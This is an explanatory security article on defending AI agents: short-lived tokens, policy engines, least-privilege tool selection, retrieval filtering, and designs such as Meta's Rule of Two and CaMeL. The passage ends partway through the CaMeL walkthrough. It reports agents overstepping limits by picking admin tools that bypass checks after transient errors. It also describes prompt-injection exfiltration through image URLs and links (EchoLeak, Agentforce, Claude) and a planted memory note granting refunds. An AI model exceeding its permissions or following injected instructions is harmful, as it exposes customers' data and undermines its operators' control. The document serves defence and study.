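Standards for faster revocation are still developing. The draft *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that a security tool can send to an identity service to revoke all of a user's tokens. A system that never contacts the identity service would still need some way to learn about the revocation. Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson were among the organisations that asked NIST for agent identities with limited permissions and revocation at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

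If a token can't be revoked immediately, its lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. The table below compares two stolen tokens, assuming that the thief gets each one as soon as the shop issues it and that nobody notices. Each token can open any customer record, at 60 look-ups a minute, and pay refunds within the shop's cap of $5,000 a day.

| | 90-day token | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
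| Time available to the thief | 129,600 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Customer records exposed | All 200,000, after about 56 hours | 900 |
| Refunds paid | About $450,000 | $5,000, or $10,000 across midnight |

The token's short lifetime greatly reduces the exposure of records but doesn't limit the first day's refunds, because a thief could reach the daily cap long before the token expired. It wouldn't have prevented PocketOS's data loss either, since the deletion took only seconds. Narrow permissions help in both cases. If the token worked for only one customer, the thief would get one record whether the token lasted 15 minutes or 90 days.

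A thief may also be able to renew the token. Programs often hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Whoever steals both can keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the refresh token. The shop therefore has to protect whatever issues or renews its 15-minute tokens at least as carefully as it would a 90-day token.

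IDPro recommends binding tokens to the program that received them, in addition to keeping them narrow and short-lived. One such method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, requires the program to prove with each request that it holds a secret key. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the key.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

In August 2025, attackers stole data from many companies through Drift, an AI chat product for business websites. Its owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. Many of these tokens gave access to Salesforce, where companies keep customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, while others gave access to email and other services. This was standing access, meaning it remained available between tasks.

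According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from several repositories. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens, which did not require tricking the AI. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that most customers probably thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce, but because Salesloft stored the tokens, a break-in at Salesloft could expose their data too.

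From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, reproduces several of their queries, including one for up to 10,000 support cases. The attackers then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys that customers had left in it, which could give access to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

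Revocation took several rounds:

- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.
- On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection.
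- On 5 September, Salesloft took Drift offline. It also replaced the client keys that it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens.

Salesloft could not do this for customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys, which are fixed secrets that programs use to connect. Those customers had to revoke each key themselves at the service that issued it. Salesloft had also initially said the incident affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce, so a customer who relied on that statement might have left other credentials active for days. Drift came back online on 16 September, with some connections still to be restored.

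Shorter-lived access tokens alone would probably not have stopped the theft. The Hacker News reported that the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, and they had been inside the environment where Salesloft kept the credentials. Binding the tokens to a secret key would have helped only if the attackers could not take the key from that environment too.

Restricting where the tokens worked might have been more effective. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of internet addresses and that customers should treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. The attackers used other addresses, including some on the Tor anonymity network. Customers would have blocked those connections if their Salesforce accounts had accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses. Even without this restriction, narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, since a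 chat product is unlikely to need 10,000 old support cases at once.

CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The February 2026 NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions, including how companies should identify agents, issue and revoke their keys, pass a user's authority to them and link their actions to a person's approval. They proposed testing existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs verifiable identities. The project would cover agents inside companies but not agents from untrusted outside sources. It would therefore apply to the shop's support assistant but not to a customer's personal shopping agent that contacts the shop.

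The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in the November conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now accepts feedback continuously. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "super intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use. Also in September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

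The most substantial addition is a set of ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) published with three co-authors on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have an accountable identity that is separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. These principles rule out both borrowed user access and shared service accounts. Companies are to apply them according to risk, so a small shop would not need the same system as a bank.

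NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not yet meet all ten principles. It has not yet published its practice guide, which will include example systems built from commercial products. According to the August post, companies can already issue short-lived tokens with tight permissions for a single receiving system. Such tokens provide most of what the shop needs for its order look-ups.

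## Checking every tool call against a policy

A narrow, short-lived token can authorize the support assistant to refund order 512. It usually doesn't include the shop's other rules, such as how much the assistant may refund without an employee's approval or how many refunds it may make in a day. Software has to check those rules each time the model proposes a refund.

### Where the check happens

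A policy engine is software outside the model that allows or refuses each request by written rules. It acts after the model has proposed a tool call and before any other software carries it out:

1. The model proposes a $40 refund on order 512.
2. The harness sends the proposal to a gateway, which is ordinary software between the assistant and its tools.
3. The gateway looks up facts that the model did not supply, such as who owns the order, and passes everything to the policy engine.
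4. The policy engine applies the rules and returns a decision.
5. If the engine allows the refund, the gateway forwards it to the payment software, which makes its own checks and pays.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should decide at this point whether to permit each action, instead of relying on a broad credential it granted at start-up.

The shop could instead put the same rules in the system prompt or in each tool's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* compares these options with a gateway. Checks in each tool's code are more robust than rules in the system prompt, but they become hard to audit once they are scattered across many tools. A gateway keeps the rules in one place, where staff can read and test them. AWS sells such a gateway, though a company could build its own.

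The starting rule should be default deny, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing everything that no rule expressly allows. The team writes rules for the calls that the job requires, because it can't list every call a model might propose. If the shop's platform adds a tool for paying refunds as store credit, the assistant can't use it until someone writes a rule allowing it. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, call applying default deny to each tool call the most critical pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

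A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. A gateway in front of the PocketOS agent's approved tools would probably not have stopped the deletion, because the agent used a token it had found elsewhere. AWS advises companies to assume that an agent can do anything its credentials allow. The payment software should therefore accept the assistant's refunds only through the gateway, and should itself reject any that exceed the shop's limits.

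Facts can also change between the check and the payment. Suppose the policy allows 100 refunds a day and 99 have gone out. If two copies of the assistant each propose another, the gateway may read a count of 99 both times and allow both. Only the payment software can prevent this, by checking and increasing the count in a single step.

### What a rule can limit

| Limit | Question | Example in the shop |
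|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Which tools does the model see? | The refund tool is missing from the list when a ticket only asks about delivery |
| Timing | When may the model use a tool? | The assistant can pay a refund only while the ticket is open |
| Arguments | Which values does the tool accept? | The amount is at most $50 |
| Results | What does the tool return? | The payment software returns a reference number, but no card details |

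AWS's gateway applies the first kind of limit automatically. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always forbid. A shorter list gives the model fewer ways to make a mistake, but the gateway still has to refuse calls to hidden tools, because models sometimes call tools that weren't on the list.

Limits on arguments are usually the most useful for the shop, because the assistant needs to issue some refunds but not every refund the tool allows. The next section covers limits on results, along with filtering retrieved data.

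### A policy for refunds

The shop could write its refund rules like this:

The software pays a refund if the request meets all of the following conditions. The ticket must be open, and the order must belong to the customer who opened the ticket. The amount must be above $0 and no more than $50 or the order total, whichever is lower. Fewer than 100 refunds must have been made that day.

SEND the refund to a person if 1, 2 and 4 are true, and either
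  - the amount is above $50 and at most $500, or
  - the amount is above $0 and at most $50, but today's 100
    refunds are used up.

REFUSE everything else, including any refund above $500.
```

The assistant can then pay out at most $5,000 a day without an employee. Three sample calls show how the rules work:

| Proposed call | Facts from the shop's systems | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 on order 512 | Ticket open; customer's own order; total $40; 37 refunds today | Pay |
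| Refund $180 on order 640 | Ticket open; customer's own order; total $220; 38 refunds today | Send to a person |
| Refund $45 on order 733 | Ticket open; another customer's order; total $90; 38 refunds today | Refuse |

The third refund is small enough to pay, but the order belongs to someone else.

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The customer's identity comes from her signed-in session, and the other facts come from the ticket, order and payment systems. If the refund tool also took the order total from the model, a hijacked model could report $500 for a $40 lamp, and the policy engine would correctly apply the rule to a false total.

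AWS makes this distinction too. In one of its examples, a customer's membership tier comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. But another example in the same post forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool call's input. Unless other software verifies the date, a late refund could be allowed if the model supplies a recent one.

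### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

Rittenhouse and Johnson name two engines that can hold such rules, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. AWS developed Cedar, an open-source policy language whose rules either permit or forbid a request. According to AWS, Cedar refuses a request if no rule matches, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule. The shop could therefore add a rule forbidding refunds above $500, so that an overly broad "permit" rule added later couldn't allow them.

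Cedar has no loops or stored state, which keeps its decisions fast and makes its rules easier to analyse. It also means Cedar can't count the day's refunds itself, so either the gateway has to supply the count or another component has to enforce the cap. AWS similarly tells customers of its own gateway to limit request rates with a separate product in front of the tools.

Sending a refund to a person for approval also takes an extra step, because Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". If the result for the refund is "deny", the gateway can run a second check on whether the assistant may request approval for it. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose open-source engine, can return a more detailed result, such as "needs approval".

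A shop with one refund tool could write these conditions directly into its payment software. A separate engine becomes more useful as the number of tools and rules grows.

### Whether agents choose the weakest tool that works

A policy limits which tools a model may use, but the model still chooses among the permitted ones. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how models make that choice. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks in eight areas, including databases, healthcare and education. Each task comes with six tools, any one of which is enough to complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have more power than the task needs.

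The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool works. The powerful tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns. The researchers counted its choice as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, so a company would need to test the one it uses.

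In one task, a user asked an agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned a temporary error. Without retrying it or trying the other two, the agent used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment checks. Tool failures also affected stronger models. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks it chose one after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

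Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing models to prefer the least powerful tool lowered the rate, though by less once tools had failed. Yang and colleagues got better results by training models directly on tool choice. They first gave models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities.

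### Showing the model how powerful its tools are

An approach that takes less work is to label the tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, they tested an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, the labels and instruction together, and an irrelevant note about response times.

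They also noticed a weakness in the original measure. An agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one doesn't count as over-privileged, even though a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have worked. They therefore reported how often the agent used a powerful tool at any point, and how often it finished the task without one. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, show why this matters:

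| Condition | Powerful tool too early | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant note | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The instruction prevented more of this use altogether, probably because it told the model to retry at the same level of privilege. Combining the two did not work best for every model. GPT-5.2 finished 68.9% of tasks without a powerful tool when it had only the instruction, and 65.8% when it had both.

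Caution led some models to finish fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without help it finished only 19.9% of tasks, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. Labels reduced Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%. In 296 of the 544 tasks, the model called a tool that didn't exist.

Parkinson and colleagues also ran the tasks without any errors on two Qwen models, which then used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. This suggests having the shop's harness retry temporary errors itself, so that the model doesn't have to decide what to do about them. The harness would need to confirm that the first attempt hadn't gone through, or it might pay a refund twice. Removing unnecessary tools is safer still. If the assistant has a tool that edits one order, it doesn't also need one that can change any record in the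 database.

### Treating privilege as a cost

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose going further than labels. An agent would start with little access and pay for temporary additions from a budget that refills over time. Its owner would set the most it could ever request. The cost per minute is

**cost = s × the sum of (w × h) over all temporary permissions**

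Here w is the power of the permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of permissions:

**s = 1 / (1 − the share of the combination already present)**

In the example, the forbidden combination is text from strangers, private data, and the ability to change things or send data out. The value of s is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system always refuses a call that would add the third.

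Suppose a coding agent has read public comments written by strangers and must now fix a program. Permission to read the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission brings the agent closer to the forbidden combination, so holding both uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that asks for write access only after finding the fault uses 93 units in the simulation, compared with 240 if it holds both permissions for 20 minutes.

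Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and did not test the idea on real agents. The labelling experiment gives some reason to doubt that visible prices alone would change a model's behaviour much. The budget would work even if the model ignored the prices, because software outside the model would withdraw the temporary permissions when the budget ran out. The budget would limit how much access a hijacked agent could hold and for how long, though the agent could still leak a file within seconds.

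### Systems that fit permissions to the task

Three research systems try to work out what an agent should be able to do at a given moment, and they enforce those limits outside the model.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes permissions as a resource plus an action, such as reading the calendar for January 2024. Each application supplies a function that works out from a call's arguments which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. In the shop, a refund on order 512 might require "customer 118, order 512, refund", which a permission to read that order wouldn't cover.

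The method depends on the application's function being correct. If a function reports that a call reads only January when it reads until mid-February, AC4A can't detect the error. AC4A also works with agents that use web pages, by hiding the parts an agent isn't allowed to see. But any part of a page that nobody has assigned to a resource stays visible, whereas a default-deny policy would hide it. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, but did not measure how often it stops attacks or blocks legitimate work.

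*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write the rules for each task. The rules cover both tools and arguments, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. As the agent gathers information, the language model may propose changes to the rules. A solver, software that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. Progent applies the changes automatically unless they would allow such a call, in which case they need approval.

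For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The email asks for a summary in Slack, a messaging service, so the agent needs approval to read other emails and post messages. One of the other emails contains a hostile instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this instruction misleads the model that writes the rules, sending email would require a new permission, which the approver can refuse.

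Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the agent's ordinary work. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both results come from a setting that approved every proposed addition automatically. When a person reviewed the rules and additions for AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and 6% of the changes needed a decision.

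*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on correct and complete rules, and warns that hostile text in a tool's results may cause an update to relax them. The solver can show that new rules allow more, but not whether the change is justified. Progent also assumes that the user is honest and derives the first rules from the user's request, but the shop's support desk receives requests from strangers. If the shop derived permissions from the text of a ticket, a customer could ask for a refund on someone else's order and the rules could allow it. The shop has to base permissions on the signed-in customer's identity instead.

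*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) focuses on which tools the model is shown. Its method, RACG, reveals a risky tool only when the next step towards the goal requires it and a trusted source has authorised its use. An email assistant asked to summarise a message is not shown the tool for sending one. If the task is to send a reply, the tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

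In a test of RACG, a simulated agent faced 240 attacks and obeyed every hostile instruction it could. Every attack succeeded when the agent could see all the tools. When it saw only the tools needed for the next step, regardless of risk, 25% succeeded, and with RACG none did. Seven real models also made the dangerous call in 25% of attacks without the risk check and in none with it.

The test's design almost guarantees the zero, because it didn't let an agent call a hidden tool. A real gateway has to block such calls too, since a model can try to call tools it wasn't shown, as Llama did with nonexistent ones. The protection also fails if hostile text can create the authorisation, for example if an email can mark its own sender as a confirmed recipient.

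### When narrow rules block legitimate work

The main objection to all these controls is that nobody can foresee every legitimate task. Suppose a lamp sent as a gift arrives broken. The recipient opens a ticket, but the policy blocks the refund because the order belongs to the friend who bought the lamp. If this happens often, employees may loosen the rule until it no longer protects anyone.

One approach is to derive the rules from the task, as Progent does. In the AgentDojo tests, the first set of rules alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 2.5%, which suggests that a request often contains enough information to set useful limits. This works best when the user is trustworthy, such as an employee who asks an agent to organise her own files.

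A policy can also be learned from records of past use. Parkinson and colleagues suggest regularly reviewing the access log. If an agent has needed the same temporary permission in a large share of its recent tasks, the system proposes making it permanent. If a permanent permission goes unused, the system proposes removing it. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use shows that an agent needs a permission but not that it is safe to keep. Rules learned from logs can also preserve old mistakes, such as allowing undeserved refunds because an assistant has been paying them for months.

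Software can also generate rules from a program's code, but those rules may allow more than the program needs. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI building not security for AI buildings* describes one such tool from AWS and repeats AWS's warning that the tool is designed to keep programs working rather than to minimise permissions.

The third reply is to measure false refusals, meaning legitimate actions that the rules block. Iyer and Babu did this for RACG. RACG scores each route to a goal by its length and risk, and a setting determines how much the risk counts. When the setting was too low, RACG chose short but dangerous routes and then blocked them for lack of authorisation, so half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed. With a higher setting, none failed, and protection against attacks was unchanged. These were artificial tasks with carefully labelled tools, so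 a company can't assume that its own rate will be zero.

The objection is weaker for the shop than for a general-purpose agent, because the shop's assistant does only a few things and an employee can handle the rest. By the earlier estimate, each false refusal costs about $1 in employee time and makes the customer wait. The assistant can pass the gift recipient's ticket to an employee, so the shop doesn't have to give it permission to refund other people's orders.

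### Testing the policy before release

The shop should first list sample calls and the decision it expects for each. The list should include amounts on both sides of every limit, such as $50.00 and $50.01, as well as zero, negative and missing amounts. Mistakes at the limits are easy to make. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

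The tests should also include sequences of calls. Under the refund policy above, the assistant can't refund $90 at once without an employee, but it can refund $45 twice on the same order. It could also refund a $40 lamp twice. The shop should apply the limits in conditions 3 and 4, and the $50 and $500 limits for sending a refund to a person, to the order's total refunds, including the proposed one. The second $45 refund would then go to a person, and the policy engine would refuse the second refund on the lamp.

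Some errors are hard to find with sample calls. Cedar's analysis tool treats the rules as mathematical formulas. It can detect a rule that never allows anything, such as one that requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member, or a rule that allows everything because its conditions cover every possible amount.

The same tool can compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the added condition looks stricter. For example, the new version allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused. When the shop corrects its refund policy, the comparison should show that the new version allows no refund that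 the old one refused. The analysis can't check whether the rules match what the shop wants, or whether a date supplied by the model is true.

Next, the shop can run the policy on past tickets without letting it block anything. At 100 refund requests a day, a month of tickets contains about 3,000. If employees judge 2,900 of them legitimate and the policy would have refused 58 of those, the false refusal rate is 2%. Employees should read the 58 tickets to see whether the refusals have a common cause, such as gifts. A small sample can mislead. If the policy refuses none of 300 legitimate requests, the actual false refusal rate could be about 1%. Past tickets may contain few attacks, so the shop has to add some of its own.

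The last two tests check the software that enforces the rules. In a test environment, an engineer should use the assistant's own credential to send a $600 refund directly to the payment software, which should reject it. The engineer should then switch off the policy engine and propose a $40 refund. The gateway should hold or refuse it until the engine is running again.

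## Limiting the data the model sees and where it can send it

A policy engine can correctly approve an order look-up and still let the model read more than the ticket requires. Once a stranger's address is in the model's context (all the text it is working from), any reply might repeat it. So the shop also has to limit what enters the context and where the assistant's output can go.

Much of a model's data arrives through retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents or records for material related to a request and adds the best matches to the context. If a customer writes that her new lamp flickers, the harness might search the help articles and old tickets and give the model the five closest passages. The old tickets are useful because they contain solutions that worked, but they also contain the names, addresses and complaints of the people who wrote them.

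### Filtering the search by the user's rights

In their September 2026 guidance, Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to use their existing access rules to limit the search to what the user may see, and to filter the results before the model receives them. If a person cannot open a record in the normal app, an agent working for that person should not be able to open it either. They advise against letting an agent such as the shop's retrieve everything and telling it not to reveal other customers' details. Help Net Security reports that such an agent will disclose more as soon as someone persuades it to.

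In the shop, the harness would take the customer's number from her signed-in session and add it to every search. The model could choose the search words but not the customer number. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent without this limit, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.

Filtering by access rights during the search, rather than afterwards, keeps the software from missing passages the customer is allowed to see. If it picks the five closest passages from all tickets and then removes those she isn't allowed to see, none may remain, even though one of her own tickets ranked sixth. A search index usually holds copies of documents, and these need the same access rules as the originals. Otherwise, a document that an employee makes private may stay searchable until the next index update.

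A strict filter also hides the useful solutions in other customers' tickets. An employee can copy those into help articles, without the personal details.

### Returning fewer fields and removing secrets

A customer may see her whole order, but the model rarely needs all of it:

| Ticket | What the model needs | What the tool can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | Status, carrier, expected delivery date | Address, phone number, payment details |
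| "My lamp arrived broken" | Item, price, delivery date, earlier refunds | Phone number, payment details |
| "Please change my address" | Whether the parcel has left | Purchase history, payment details |

The tool's code should choose the fields. If the model can choose them, a hijacked model can ask for everything.

Tickets may also contain secrets that nobody meant to store. The attackers in the Salesloft Drift case searched stolen support cases for passwords and cloud keys. Redaction software can replace such secrets with a placeholder before a ticket enters the search index. It works better on secrets with a fixed format, such as card numbers, than on a password in the middle of a sentence. Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend filters that remove personal data from the model's output, which may catch some of what the earlier steps missed.

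### Keeping customers' sessions and memory apart

A session is one continuous conversation with its own context. The shop should start a new session for every ticket, so that nothing from one customer's ticket is still in the context when the next one arrives.

Saved data outlasts the session, so the harness should file memory notes and summaries under the customer's number and load only that customer's records. It should do the same with saved replies. If the harness stores the answer to "Where is my parcel?" and reuses it for the next person who asks, that person receives someone else's delivery details, even without an attack or a mistake by the model.

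Memory can be untrustworthy even when it is kept separate. A customer could write a ticket that makes the assistant save the note "this customer gets refunds without returning items", and a later session might act on it. The shop should treat notes based on tickets with the same suspicion as the tickets themselves. Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory among their eleven case studies of real attacks.

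### Links and images as outgoing channels

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an assistant with no email tool can still leak data through a link or an image. For example, a hijacked model can put an image in its reply with a URL that points to an attacker's server and ends with a customer's email address. When someone opens the reply, their browser requests the image, and the attacker's server records the request, including the email address.

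Researchers at Aim Labs found a similar leak, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an outsider could extract data by sending one crafted email. The email led Copilot to put private data into a link's address, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

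Limiting Copilot to data the user could read would probably not have prevented the leak, because the employee using it had access to the leaked data. Microsoft had a filter for hostile instructions and a step that removed links, but the attack evaded both. A complete block on outside addresses in Copilot's answers would have stopped the leak even after the model had followed the email's instructions.

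Such blocks are easy to get slightly wrong. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, collects several examples:

- Salesforce's Agentforce could load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers registered it and received the email addresses of sales contacts.
- Anthropic's Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on those pages.
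- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Those emails could load outside images, so opening one could leak links to the user's files.

The Copilot Cowork case is the most relevant to the shop because it shows that limiting an email to a fixed recipient is not enough. The shop's software should also remove outside images and allow links only to the shop's own site.

In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. This makes stolen data much harder to send out, but hostile text can still reach the model, so an answer may still be wrong. The setting also removes some useful functions, so OpenAI's security chief recommends it for people at higher risk.

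### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent can leak data this way when it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker uses the untrusted content to tell the agent what to fetch, and receives the data through the outgoing channel. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. Rittenhouse and Johnson likewise tell companies that no single component should have all three.

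Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, is a broader version. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or some other reliable check on its actions.

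"Changing state" means altering something, such as an order. Willison's rule covers only data theft, not a hijacked assistant that cancels orders or pays refunds. Meta's rule covers both. Willison (2025) welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers* and considered Meta's rule the best practical advice available.

Posting on Hacker News as simonw (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if it reads strangers' text and can change things. For example, an agent that turns customer reviews into posts on the shop's home page could publish an attacker's message. Meta warns that the rule is not sufficient and does not cover an agent's own mistakes, such as taking the jacket from another customer's order.

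Meta describes three ways to remove one property from an email assistant that has all three. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outgoing channel before opening internal data.

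These restrictions would matter less if models reliably ignored hostile instructions, and some evidence suggests they are improving. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models in the coding agent Claude Code. Willison wants more independent confirmation. Even if the attacks were independent of one another, zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%.

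Attackers also adapt to a defence once they can study it. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their original evaluations. Willison reports that the researchers' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and that human attackers competing for a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

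### Splitting the support assistant

The support assistant has all three of Meta's properties. The shop can divide the work so that the model reading the tickets has no access to the records or the email account:

| Part | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading model | The ticket | Fill in a form with a request type and an order number |
| Order software | The form and the signed-in customer's records | Look up the order, apply the refund policy and choose a reply template |
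| Sending software | The template and the order details | Email the address on the customer's account |

Only the reading model is an AI model. Its form accepts just a few request types, such as "late parcel" or "broken item". The reading model might try to follow the hostile ticket that asked for fifty customers' details to go to an outside account, but the form has no field for such a request, and the sending software takes the recipient from the customer's account. The model can still wrongly report that a lamp is broken, so the refund policy remains necessary.

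For unusual tickets that templates cannot answer, a second model could draft a reply from the ticket and that customer's order. This model would see both untrusted text and private data, so it should have no tools for sending or changing anything. The sending software would remove outside links and images from the draft before emailing it to the customer, or an employee could check the draft first.

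The split assistant can do less than the original. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) highlights a paper that recommends this kind of trade-off, written by 11 people from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. The paper's designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. This is a small loss for a support desk, where most tickets fall into a few types, but a large one for a general-purpose assistant.

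### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, creates a similar split for requests that no engineer planned for. In this information-flow design, software tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it can go.

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model plans the work without reading untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness that the CaMeL researchers found in his design. Hostile text could not add a step to the plan, but it could change the data used in a step, such as the address the agent sends a document to.

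Suppose a support manager at the shop writes, "Send the customer in ticket 88 her delivery date." CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: open the ticket, find the customer's email address, look up the delivery date and send it.
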